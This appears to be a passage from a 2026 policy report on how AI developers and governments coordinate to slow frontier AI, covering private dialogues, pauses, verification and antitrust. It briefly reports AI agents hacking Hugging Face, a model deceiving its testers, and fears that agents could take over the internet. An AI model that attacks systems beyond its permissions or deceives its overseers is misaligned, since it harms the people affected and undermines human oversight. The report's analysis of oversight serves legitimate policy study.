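An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose two chief executives discuss delaying their next models, and each would agree with a probability of 80% in private but only 50% in front of investors. If their decisions are independent, they reach a deal 64% of the time in private and 25% of the time in public. Suppose companies keep 30% of secret deals and 90% of public ones. The chance of reaching a deal that lasts is about 19% in private and 23% in public. If the executives negotiate in private and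 publish the result, and companies keep published deals 90% of the time, the chance rises to about 58%.

That last figure is optimistic because it assumes executives bargain just as freely when they know the public will read the result. They may instead protect themselves by agreeing on something vaguer.

Governments sometimes keep secret promises. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey, a concession his brother, the president, did not want to make openly. The missiles were gone by the following spring. The Soviet government could check that they had been removed, but an AI developer can't easily tell whether a rival has stopped a training run.

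Privacy also makes it easier to admit a problem. A developer whose model has deceived its testers may tell a rival long before telling investors. The rival has to decide whether the warning is honest or an attempt to slow its work. The rival may also be listening for weaknesses. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials have recommended AI safety talks with China partly because the talks offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. If both sides attend to learn about each other's weaknesses, they have a reason to hide their own.

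### The king's meeting at Dumfries House

The September 2026 meeting at Dumfries House led to private negotiations and a published text. Stan reported that about 30 executives, policymakers and researchers took part. They included Jensen Huang, Demis Hassabis, Sarah Friar, Britain's AI minister Kanishka Narayan, and people from Anthropic, according to Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*.

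The meeting was private, but the Royal Family published the king's speech. He told his guests that people wanted reassurance "that we will not lose control of our destiny, or our souls". Friar called for joint work on safety, and Hassabis said AGI was a few years away. A competitor could take Hassabis's forecast as a reason to be cautious or to hurry.

The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions of international affairs, ran further confidential talks over the next 11 weeks. It published ten principles on 4 December, when the king held a reception at Buckingham Palace. He said there had been "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but also a "remarkable willingness to listen", according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026)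 does not describe who disagreed or what anyone gave up. The principles could therefore be a hard-won compromise, or what was left after everyone removed the parts they disliked.

It is also unclear who promised what. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls the companies signatories, but Faisal reports that the principles have no list of signatories. In its announcement, Ditchley credits participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon with helping to develop the principles, but does not say that their employers agreed to follow them. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with national governments, said "we welcome" the principles, which is weaker than promising to follow them. A company can hardly face an audience cost for breaking a promise if it can deny having made one.

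### What the ten principles ask of a company

In paraphrase, the headings printed by The New Statesman (Ghana)'s *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026) are:

1. AI is essential to human progress.
2. It is common sense to be careful with the most advanced AI.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Power brings responsibility, and those who hold it should be accountable.
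5. Humans must remain accountable when the stakes are highest.
6. The principles cover the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. Developers should design AI to be safe, honest and transparent.
8. People should share AI's benefits and burdens fairly.
9. AI should create more fulfilling and dignified work.
10. AI should improve education, especially for young and disadvantaged people.

The second principle comes closest to limiting the race, but it sets no standard of care. Anthropic could cite it to justify delaying a model by six weeks, and a rival could cite it to justify releasing one after a three-day safety check. A company in a hurry could easily defend itself by citing the first principle. Under the seventh, developers should be transparent, but there is no deadline, so it would not have settled whether Google published its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro too late. The text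 also includes a call for developers to address "potential existential risks", according to ABC News, but a company that already has a safety framework can reply that it does.

Each principle comes with practical implications, some of them more specific. One, described in Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security. A hospital that lets software decide who gets treatment might have to hire staff to hear appeals, and its supplier might have to redesign the product. EU law has given people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions since 2018, so a right of appeal would change more in countries without such a law, though even there it would not slow the training of a new model.

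According to another passage, data centres built without consulting local people may prove politically unsustainable. A company could take that warning seriously out of self-interest alone. Under the principles, children and vulnerable adults should also get special protection from manipulation by AI. This could cost revenue for a company that makes money from chatbots that keep teenagers talking, although nobody checks compliance.

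A frontier developer could therefore accept all ten principles without changing a release date. Ditchley wrote in its announcement that the aim is to describe values and limits against which people can judge their choices, "not to prescribe a regulatory system." Hassabis valued the principles because they look "beyond regulation" to deeper human questions, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Stuart Russell welcomed them too, but told the BBC that companies can't keep acting as though they alone decide what happens.

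Thesis9 suggests that campaigners and journalists could quote the principles against a company that violates them. This would work best for the right of appeal, because an outsider can check whether a product offers one, and worst for prudence, the principle that matters most to the race. Unlike the principles, the White House Accord has deadlines.

The principles may still influence governments. Andy Burnham, who attended the reception, wants a G20 agreement that keeps humans in control of AI, and the fifth principle is similar. But he had set out his guardrails four days before Ditchley published anything. His AI minister had been at the September meeting, so the government and the meeting could each have influenced the other.

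### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Scientists have asked for much more, partly because most of them don't have to answer to a frontier company's investors. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Ditchley also hosted the first meeting, shortly before the Bletchley summit. The scientists talk in private and then publish a statement.

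| Meeting | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Registration of powerful models, independent audits, and at least a third of developers' AI research spending for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Bans on AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, helps build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its makers |
| Venice, September 2024 | An international body to prepare for AI emergencies, proof of safety from developers, and research on verification |
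| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances from developers, global red lines that others can verify, and research on AI that is safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Joint action against the spread of AI tools for cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Some of these requests would change competitive incentives if governments adopted them. Under the Oxford proposal, a company that spends $9 billion a year on AI research would have to spend at least $3 billion of it on safety. No leading developer is known to have accepted that share. The Venice statement, as published by Noema, suggests that countries could make market access depend on compliance with global standards. A developer that ignored the standards would then lose foreign customers, which could hurt it far more than the fines in California or New York.

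If these meetings influenced policy, the clearest sign is the statement that ministers signed in Seoul in May 2024. Two months earlier, the Beijing dialogue had called for red lines on weapons, deception and self-copying, and the ministers named all three as examples of severe risk. But AI companies and safety researchers had been testing for self-copying and help with weapons since at least 2023, so the ministers could have found these ideas elsewhere. Bengio also chaired the scientific report whose interim version appeared in time for Seoul, so he had another way to reach the same ministers. In any case, governments never agreed on the thresholds.

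The group also has connections in China. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who has chaired a government expert committee on AI governance, signed the Beijing statement. They could explain the scientists' arguments to officials who would not read an open letter from Western academics. These connections are evidence of access, but officials may listen politely without changing anything.

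The Safe AI Forum organised the latest dialogue with Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Participants warned that groups with limited technical skill could have some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. They asked for cooperation against this threat, which was an easier request than the one about research budgets because neither Washington nor Beijing would gain from such attacks. The two governments agreed on their incident channel five months later, but OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in the meantime, which gave officials a more obvious reason to act.

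### A long-running US-China dialogue

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Fu Ying led the Chinese side in its early years, and John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, led the American side. Participants have discussed how humans should control AI-enabled weapons and have worked on a shared glossary of AI terms.

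A glossary can prevent misunderstandings between negotiators. If they had already agreed on what counts as a military decision, for example, they could have avoided the confusion over Scott Bessent's two versions of the Shenzhen understanding. Unofficial experts can spend months on such definitions without anyone treating their suggestions as government concessions.

The 2024 Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons is this dialogue's most plausible effect on policy. Only China's public position had changed, and Fu had the contacts to pass on the argument, but American diplomats were also publicly pressing China at the time. A Chinese memo crediting the dialogue would help distinguish between the two explanations.

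### What companies tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum offers a more practical reason for secrecy. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry association in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- flaws that let users get around a model's safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to break into a model or manipulate it
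- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm

Publishing a new way around a model's safeguards could help criminals. Sharing it privately lets other developers fix the same weakness, and each company gains if the others share too. This resembles the assurance game more than the prisoner's dilemma, which may explain why competitors could agree to share without a penalty for breaking the agreement.

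Warnings about dangerous capabilities could matter more to the race. Suppose OpenAI tells Anthropic that an unreleased model can design a dangerous virus. Anthropic learns that the danger is real and that the capability is within reach, so the warning could lead it to slow down or speed up. The agreement does not require a company to slow down after a warning. Because the exchanges are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether any company has slowed down voluntarily.

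Companies also negotiate in pairs. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. They had run a similar exercise in 2025. Testing only public models would not have required either company to reveal its next one. If they could not agree even to this, private talks alone are unlikely to produce an agreement to train more slowly, which would demand more of them and could break competition law.

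### Why influence is hard to prove

Hosts of private meetings usually keep the records closed. Executives may not want to admit that a meeting changed their position, and may enjoy the credit for listening even if it didn't. People from Anthropic had been taking part in Ditchley's confidential talks when the company announced its six-week training delay on 30 November. But Dario Amodei had already announced a slowdown in September, so the talks may have had nothing to do with the delay.

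Participants also choose whether to attend. Bengio and Zhang signed each of the first three IDAIS statements, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. People who return repeatedly probably believed in cooperation before they arrived, so their agreement with one another doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Agreement from an executive who had publicly dismissed the danger would be more informative.

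Most accounts of success come from people with a stake in it. Ditchley's director called the king's guests an "extraordinary gathering". In *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026), the king's own charity welcomed the principles and thanked those who had contributed to them. Zhang founded Tsinghua AIR, the institute that reported on the London dialogue. These accounts are not necessarily wrong, but a host who needs donors and future guests has little reason to report that a meeting achieved nothing.

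Historians eventually got access to some records of Pugwash, the Cold War meetings of scientists on nuclear weapons. Hosts of AI safety meetings could allow similar scrutiny by keeping minutes and agreeing to release them after, say, five years. In the meantime, an unusual definition that appeared first in a private draft and then in a law would be better evidence of influence than a phrase such as "human control", which almost everyone uses. The most convincing testimony would come from someone with a reason to deny the influence, such as an official who had opposed the policy.

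A host could also measure beliefs directly by asking each guest, before and after a meeting, to anonymously estimate how likely their rivals are to hold back. The host could then publish the averages. In an assurance game, even a modest rise in these estimates could matter if it crossed the threshold at which restraint becomes the better choice. Guests might write what they thought the host wanted to read, so researchers would still have to compare the answers with what the companies did next.

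## The slowdown calls of 2026 and the problem of checking rivals

The events of 2026 suggest that awareness of the danger is not enough to slow AI companies down. Executives and researchers at the leading developers publicly called for a slower pace several times between June and November, and OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some of their work. No international meeting clearly prompted these calls or delays. Most of the calls came with the condition that companies would hold back for long only if they could be sure their rivals were doing the same.

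### Anthropic's June statement and the July petition

On 4 June Anthropic called for "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. Its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who runs its research institute, wanted a system that would let developers verify that rivals worldwide had slowed down, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. Without one, they argued, the least cautious developers could catch up. Their position implied that Anthropic would slow down if it could see that the others had.

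Anthropic promised to study such a system but did not delay anything. It disclosed at the same time that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its code, as Axios noted. Its own research therefore probably explains the timing better than any meeting does. Commercial interest is harder to rule out, because the company was preparing to sell shares and a warning about a product's power can also advertise it. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace.

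The "Pacing the Frontier" petition followed on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. It had 1,224 signatures within about a day, and its website shows 1,386 (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

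The hack probably explains much of the alarm, but the petition is weaker evidence of staff pressure than it seems. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough count in which the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. xAI was conspicuously missing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, accused the signatories of "softpedaling" the danger.

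The petition did, however, create some of the common knowledge that optimists expect from summits. Without meeting, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta could each see that the other had signed, and that Anthropic's chief executive had too.

### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI was the first to change its behavior. On 7 August it paused some work on its next model, Astra, after finding that the model might be able to discover and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

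The new precautions required substantial resources. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring systems needed extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used, according to 财联社's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026). It also moved researchers to alignment work, which aims to make a model reliably do what people intend.

The Hugging Face incident is the best explanation. OpenAI's researchers took about a week to discover what their own system had done, according to 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*. Altman said that no single event had settled the matter and that several research findings had also worried the company. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) noted that Senator Bernie Sanders was adding political pressure by threatening action in the Senate.

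A voluntary commitment may also have mattered. OpenAI's safety framework requires protections during development, not just before release, once a model reaches its "critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI thought Astra might have reached that level. If the framework helped to stop the work, the sceptics are wrong to treat every promise without a legal penalty as empty. But the framework predates the Seoul summit, so its effect can't be credited to the summit.

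The pause delayed Astra only briefly. OpenAI had launched it by 11 September, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Altman had said in August that the industry would eventually need common safety standards and that OpenAI would act alone until then, 智东西 reported in *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026).

### The calls in September

By 11 September Altman had told his staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Resignations and public warnings from former researchers had added to the pressure, Siddiqui reported. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped selling new $200 ChatGPT Pro subscriptions. The shortage came from demand for Astra, so it can't explain the August pause, but it may have made slower training easier to consider.

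Dario Amodei published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), at about the same time, after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a dire public warning. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which had convinced him that a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

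He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman called them a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, and Elon Musk agreed that development needed to slow down, according to ABC News. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call.

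Anthropic has since started working with such evaluators, so that promise did change its behavior. Agreeing in principle was easier than acting. On 29 November, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement, the process Amodei most wanted to slow, for a leap in the ability of its Gemini model, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

These calls came before the meetings at Dumfries House and the UN Security Council later that month, so the executives already had their concerns when they arrived.

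### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on better ones. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following.

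Amodei attributed the delay to a decision that the next models needed better security and alignment than the company then had. He said no incident had caused it. Staff and outside critics may have influenced the decision. Several well-known safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the preceding months, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned in September, was one of the speakers.

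Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. Investors may have welcomed the caution, or they may have thought the delay would cost little. The company could not have been sure how they would react, so the rise doesn't prove a commercial motive, but it makes the delay look less like a sacrifice.

Outsiders also can't tell how much work stopped. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Moving senior staff off the teams that build models is harder to explain as a trick, because it weakens those teams while the staff are away.

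### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and the delayed run can probably benefit from whatever its researchers discover.

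The waiting period could have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it at 14 days while AI took over more of the research. In that case, Lifland expects it to postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays add up over several generations of models, but during each wait researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

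The exact numbers deserve little confidence, particularly as both estimates rely on the same model. The ranking is more believable: a rule about how a company uses its best models for research probably slows progress more than starting one training run later. Neither delay comes close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

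Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But research continues during the delay, so Anthropic's progress slows less and the company doesn't fall as far behind.

### What a conditional promise needs

A company that promises to slow down if its rivals do has to decide what counts as slowing down, how it will know whether they have, and what happens if someone cheats. The definition matters because a rival could match Anthropic's delay exactly by postponing its own pretraining for six weeks, and both companies would lose only a few days of progress.

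The basic payoff table shows how detection and punishment work together. Racing gains a developer 1, whatever its rival does. If *q* is the chance that somebody catches it and *P* is the penalty, restraint pays only when

*q* × *P* > 1.

The penalty must exceed 10 if the chance of detection is 10%, 4 if it is 25%, and 2 if it is 50%. Better inspection can therefore substitute for a harsher penalty.

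Suppose breaking an agreement would earn a developer an extra $1 billion. With a 25% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be more than $4 billion to deter a violation. The largest fine Anthropic could face under the EU AI Act is about $2 billion at its recent rate of sales, which would be enough only if the chance of detection were above 50%.

False accusations weaken the incentive to comply, because an honest developer may face the penalty too. If the chance of a false accusation is *f*, the condition becomes (*q* − *f*) × *P* > 1. With a 25% chance of catching a cheat and a 5% chance of punishing an honest developer, the penalty must exceed 5.

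Rivals can sometimes punish cheating themselves by starting to race again. Suppose the payoffs in the table arrive every month and the race will last another 12 months. A developer that cheats in secret gets 4 a month instead of 3. Once its rival notices, both race and each gets 1. If discovery takes four months, the cheat gains 4 compared with complying, then loses 2 a month for eight months, a total of 16. If discovery takes 10 months, it gains 10 and loses only 4. Quick detection can therefore deter cheating without a fine, except near the end of the race.

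### Ways to check a rival

Researchers have proposed checking the buildings, chips, records and people involved in training AI. The table summarises what each method could reveal and how ready it was by late 2026.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it would miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity data | Where the largest data centres are | What the computers are doing | Usable now |
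| Chip location checks | Which country a chip is in | What the chip is computing | Software exists, but its use is optional |
| Logs or monitoring devices on chips | Whether a large training run took place | Runs on chips that nobody tracks | Mostly designs and research |
| On-site inspections | Whether records match the equipment | Sites that a country hides | No international inspectorate for AI |
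| Evaluators inside companies | How staff use new models, and whether safety rules work | Companies that refuse entry | Started at Anthropic, promised by OpenAI |

In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could show which country a chip was operating in, although customers would choose whether to install it. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make location checks compulsory for advanced chips sold abroad. Amodei supports it and two other chip bills, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Knowing where a chip is could expose smuggling, but it would not show whether a developer had broken a promise to slow down.

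Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a small record of the model weights held in its memory, and the developer would keep a detailed account of every large training run. Inspectors would then examine a sample of chips and ask the developer to show which declared run had produced each record. Governments would also have to track chip sales, or a developer could secretly train a model on chips that inspectors didn't know about.

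In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states could eventually check compliance in six largely independent ways, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. Many of the devices had not yet been built or thoroughly tested. A year later the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" believed the world still lacked the tools to control the pace of AI.

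Evaluators inside companies are easier to introduce because they need no new hardware. Under Amodei's plan, they would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and would check whether a company followed its safety practices and commitments. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Evaluators could also check the promises that matter most. For example, an evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal records might be able to determine whether its researchers used a new model during the company's 14-day waiting period, which can't be checked by satellite.

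A conditional promise would also require the evaluators to report to rivals. They could protect trade secrets by reporting only whether a company had complied. But the company could still withdraw their access, and they could report only what its systems record. OpenAI took about a week to discover its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, so an on-site evaluator might have missed it too.

### Coordinated pausing

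A paper written before the first summit offers a more complete arrangement. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed that a dangerous discovery at one company should stop work at the others as well. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models, and stops publishing related research.
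3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds protections, perhaps with an auditor's help.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The third step changes the competitive incentive because a developer that reports a dangerous model no longer gives its rivals a lead, since they have to stop too. OpenAI's pause in August resembled the second step. No agreement required Anthropic or Google DeepMind to pause too, although Amodei later argued that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

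Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme:

| Version | Who checks compliance | What happens to a company that doesn't pause |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The public, with help from whistleblowers | Criticism |
| Agreement among developers | The other developers | Contractual penalties |
| One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor can expose it |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | Fines |

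They consider voluntary pausing the easiest version to introduce but the least desirable. They find the shared auditor especially promising because one organisation would apply the same tests to everyone and could monitor compliance. A legal requirement would be stronger but harder to obtain. They wanted the shared auditor on the agenda at Bletchley Park, but the governments there did not create one.

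Alaga and Schuett do not say how dangerous a model must be to fail, which is the hardest decision in the scheme. The threshold could be so low that it repeatedly stops useful work, or so high that it never stops anything. If developers used different auditors, a company that had fallen behind might want a failed test, since the pause would give it time to catch up. A company bound by a contract could also decide that paying the penalty was cheaper than stopping.

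### Antitrust limits on agreements between rivals

Two chief executives who agree to delay their next models may be breaking the law. American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. The European Union has similar rules and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

A safety motive is not a reliable defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that the association could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

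Antitrust regulators also have good reason to distrust joint delays. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. AI companies could similarly call a joint delay a safety measure when its real effect was to keep prices high.

Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. That is true of OpenAI's own decisions, since a company can lawfully slow down alone. But Amodei's second step requires companies to agree on limits, and he acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

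A shared auditor might reduce the antitrust risk. Alaga and Schuett suspect that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the problem, though they note that they are not antitrust experts. But separate contracts don't guarantee legality, since American courts found that book publishers had illegally coordinated e-book prices through their individual deals with Apple. The companies would be in a stronger legal position if the auditor applied a public safety standard and each company decided for itself when to release its models.

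Governments can remove much of the uncertainty about antitrust law. The US Justice Department can tell companies whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement. Under the Defense Production Act, companies that join a voluntary agreement approved by the government can gain a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies. Congress could also exempt AI safety agreements from antitrust law, or make an agreement unnecessary by requiring every developer to wait.

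### Amodei's proposals for law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for a federal law based on five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models, and the government can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
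3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access that its employees have.
4. Companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones, and an agency can lengthen the wait.
5. The government limits the pace at the frontier by stopping models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved too.

Tests and evaluators would raise the chance of detection, and the power to block a model would raise the penalty. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the new law. He would let states pass stronger rules in most areas.

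Lifland supports the first three principles and the power to block models, but he expects disputes over what counts as an unacceptable risk because the science of measuring it is immature. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than judge each model's safety. Computing power might be easier to measure than safety, though inspectors would still have to distinguish computing used for research from computing used to serve customers.

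An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of them. Gould and Bostock expect a 60-day wait to add 126 days, which would fit within that lead, but an extra year or two would exceed it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and would therefore require an international agreement. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he would use export controls to protect the American lead.

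### What a meeting could supply

Executives at a meeting could agree on definitions and choose evaluators, but they could not give anyone the power to enter a company without its consent. The table separates what developers could arrange themselves from what a government would have to add.

| What restraint needs | What developers could arrange at a meeting | What needs a state |
|---|---|---|
| A shared definition of dangerous models and slower development | A common standard, if it complies with antitrust law | Legal force |
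| Evidence from inside companies | The same evaluators with the same access | A right of entry when a company refuses |
| A penalty | Publicity and perhaps a contract | Large fines and the power to block a model |
| Permission to delay together | None | An antitrust exemption or a general rule |
| Checks on foreign developers | Voluntary access, if their governments allow it | A treaty, inspections and rules on chips |

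Governments could also use their own meetings to negotiate the measure in the last row. The United States and China have agreed only to discuss AI and report incidents, so inspections of each other's data centres are still a long way off.

A meeting between American companies could achieve something sooner. Suppose they all admitted the same evaluators, who published whether each company had kept its promises, and a company that broke one lost 1.5 as customers and staff left. That loss would deter racing, even without a fine, if the chance of detection were above two thirds. The 1.5 might be too high, since the four developers that weakened their earlier promises to pause suffered little visible loss. But they changed those promises openly, and nobody yet knows how customers and employees would react if an independent evaluator caught a company cheating in secret.

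## What meetings achieved in other fields

Nobody yet knows how AI developers would behave under outside inspection, but governments and other industries have been trying treaties, pauses and pledges for decades. Their record gives some support to each of the three views of AI safety meetings.

### Whether treaties work

Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the broadest test of treaties in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They looked for every quantitative study of what treaties among three or more countries had achieved. Poirier told Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?* that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. About 82 of those studies gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

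The studies measured outcomes as different as pollution and child labour, so to compare six policy areas, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). Poirier and Hoffman explain in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The researchers found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Child labour rose in countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, while joining the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with a fall.

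Among the evaluated treaties outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This supports sceptics' doubts about promises without penalties, but the evidence is thin because only two of these treaties had enforcement mechanisms, according to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*.

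Trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, perhaps because countries can retaliate with their own tariffs. The AI summit declarations give signatories no similar benefit to withdraw from a country that breaks its commitments, though an agreement on access to chips or markets could provide one.

The study gives optimists some support because treaties appeared to have larger effects when measured at signing than at ratification or later. Poirier thinks the negotiations themselves, with their news coverage and contact between officials, may matter more than the law that follows. But the same pattern could appear if governments signed when they were already changing their policies, or if the effects wore off. Smaller negotiations seemed to do better, which is a bad sign for a declaration with 90 signatories.

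One limit of the method is that a higher Z-statistic doesn't necessarily mean a larger effect. A treaty that cuts pollution by 2%, with a standard error of 0.5 points, has a Z-statistic of 4, while one that cuts it by 20%, with a standard error of 10 points, has a Z-statistic of 2, although it may do far more good. The study also left out treaties between two countries, so it provides little evidence about a possible agreement between the United States and China.

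The selection effect that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described could also distort the results. But *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can both attract states already willing to comply and hold them to their commitments. Evidence of selection therefore doesn't prove that a treaty had no effect.

### Who checks arms control agreements

Most arms control agreements have had weaker checks on compliance than their reputation suggests. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how compliance was checked. Nearly 40% had no oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

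Strict inspections don't seem to deter governments from ratifying treaties. Using the same database, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, found no significant link between how intrusive a treaty's verification was and how many signatories failed to ratify it. They suspect that domestic politics matters more. They also point out that AI companies, unlike armies, can move to a country with laxer rules.

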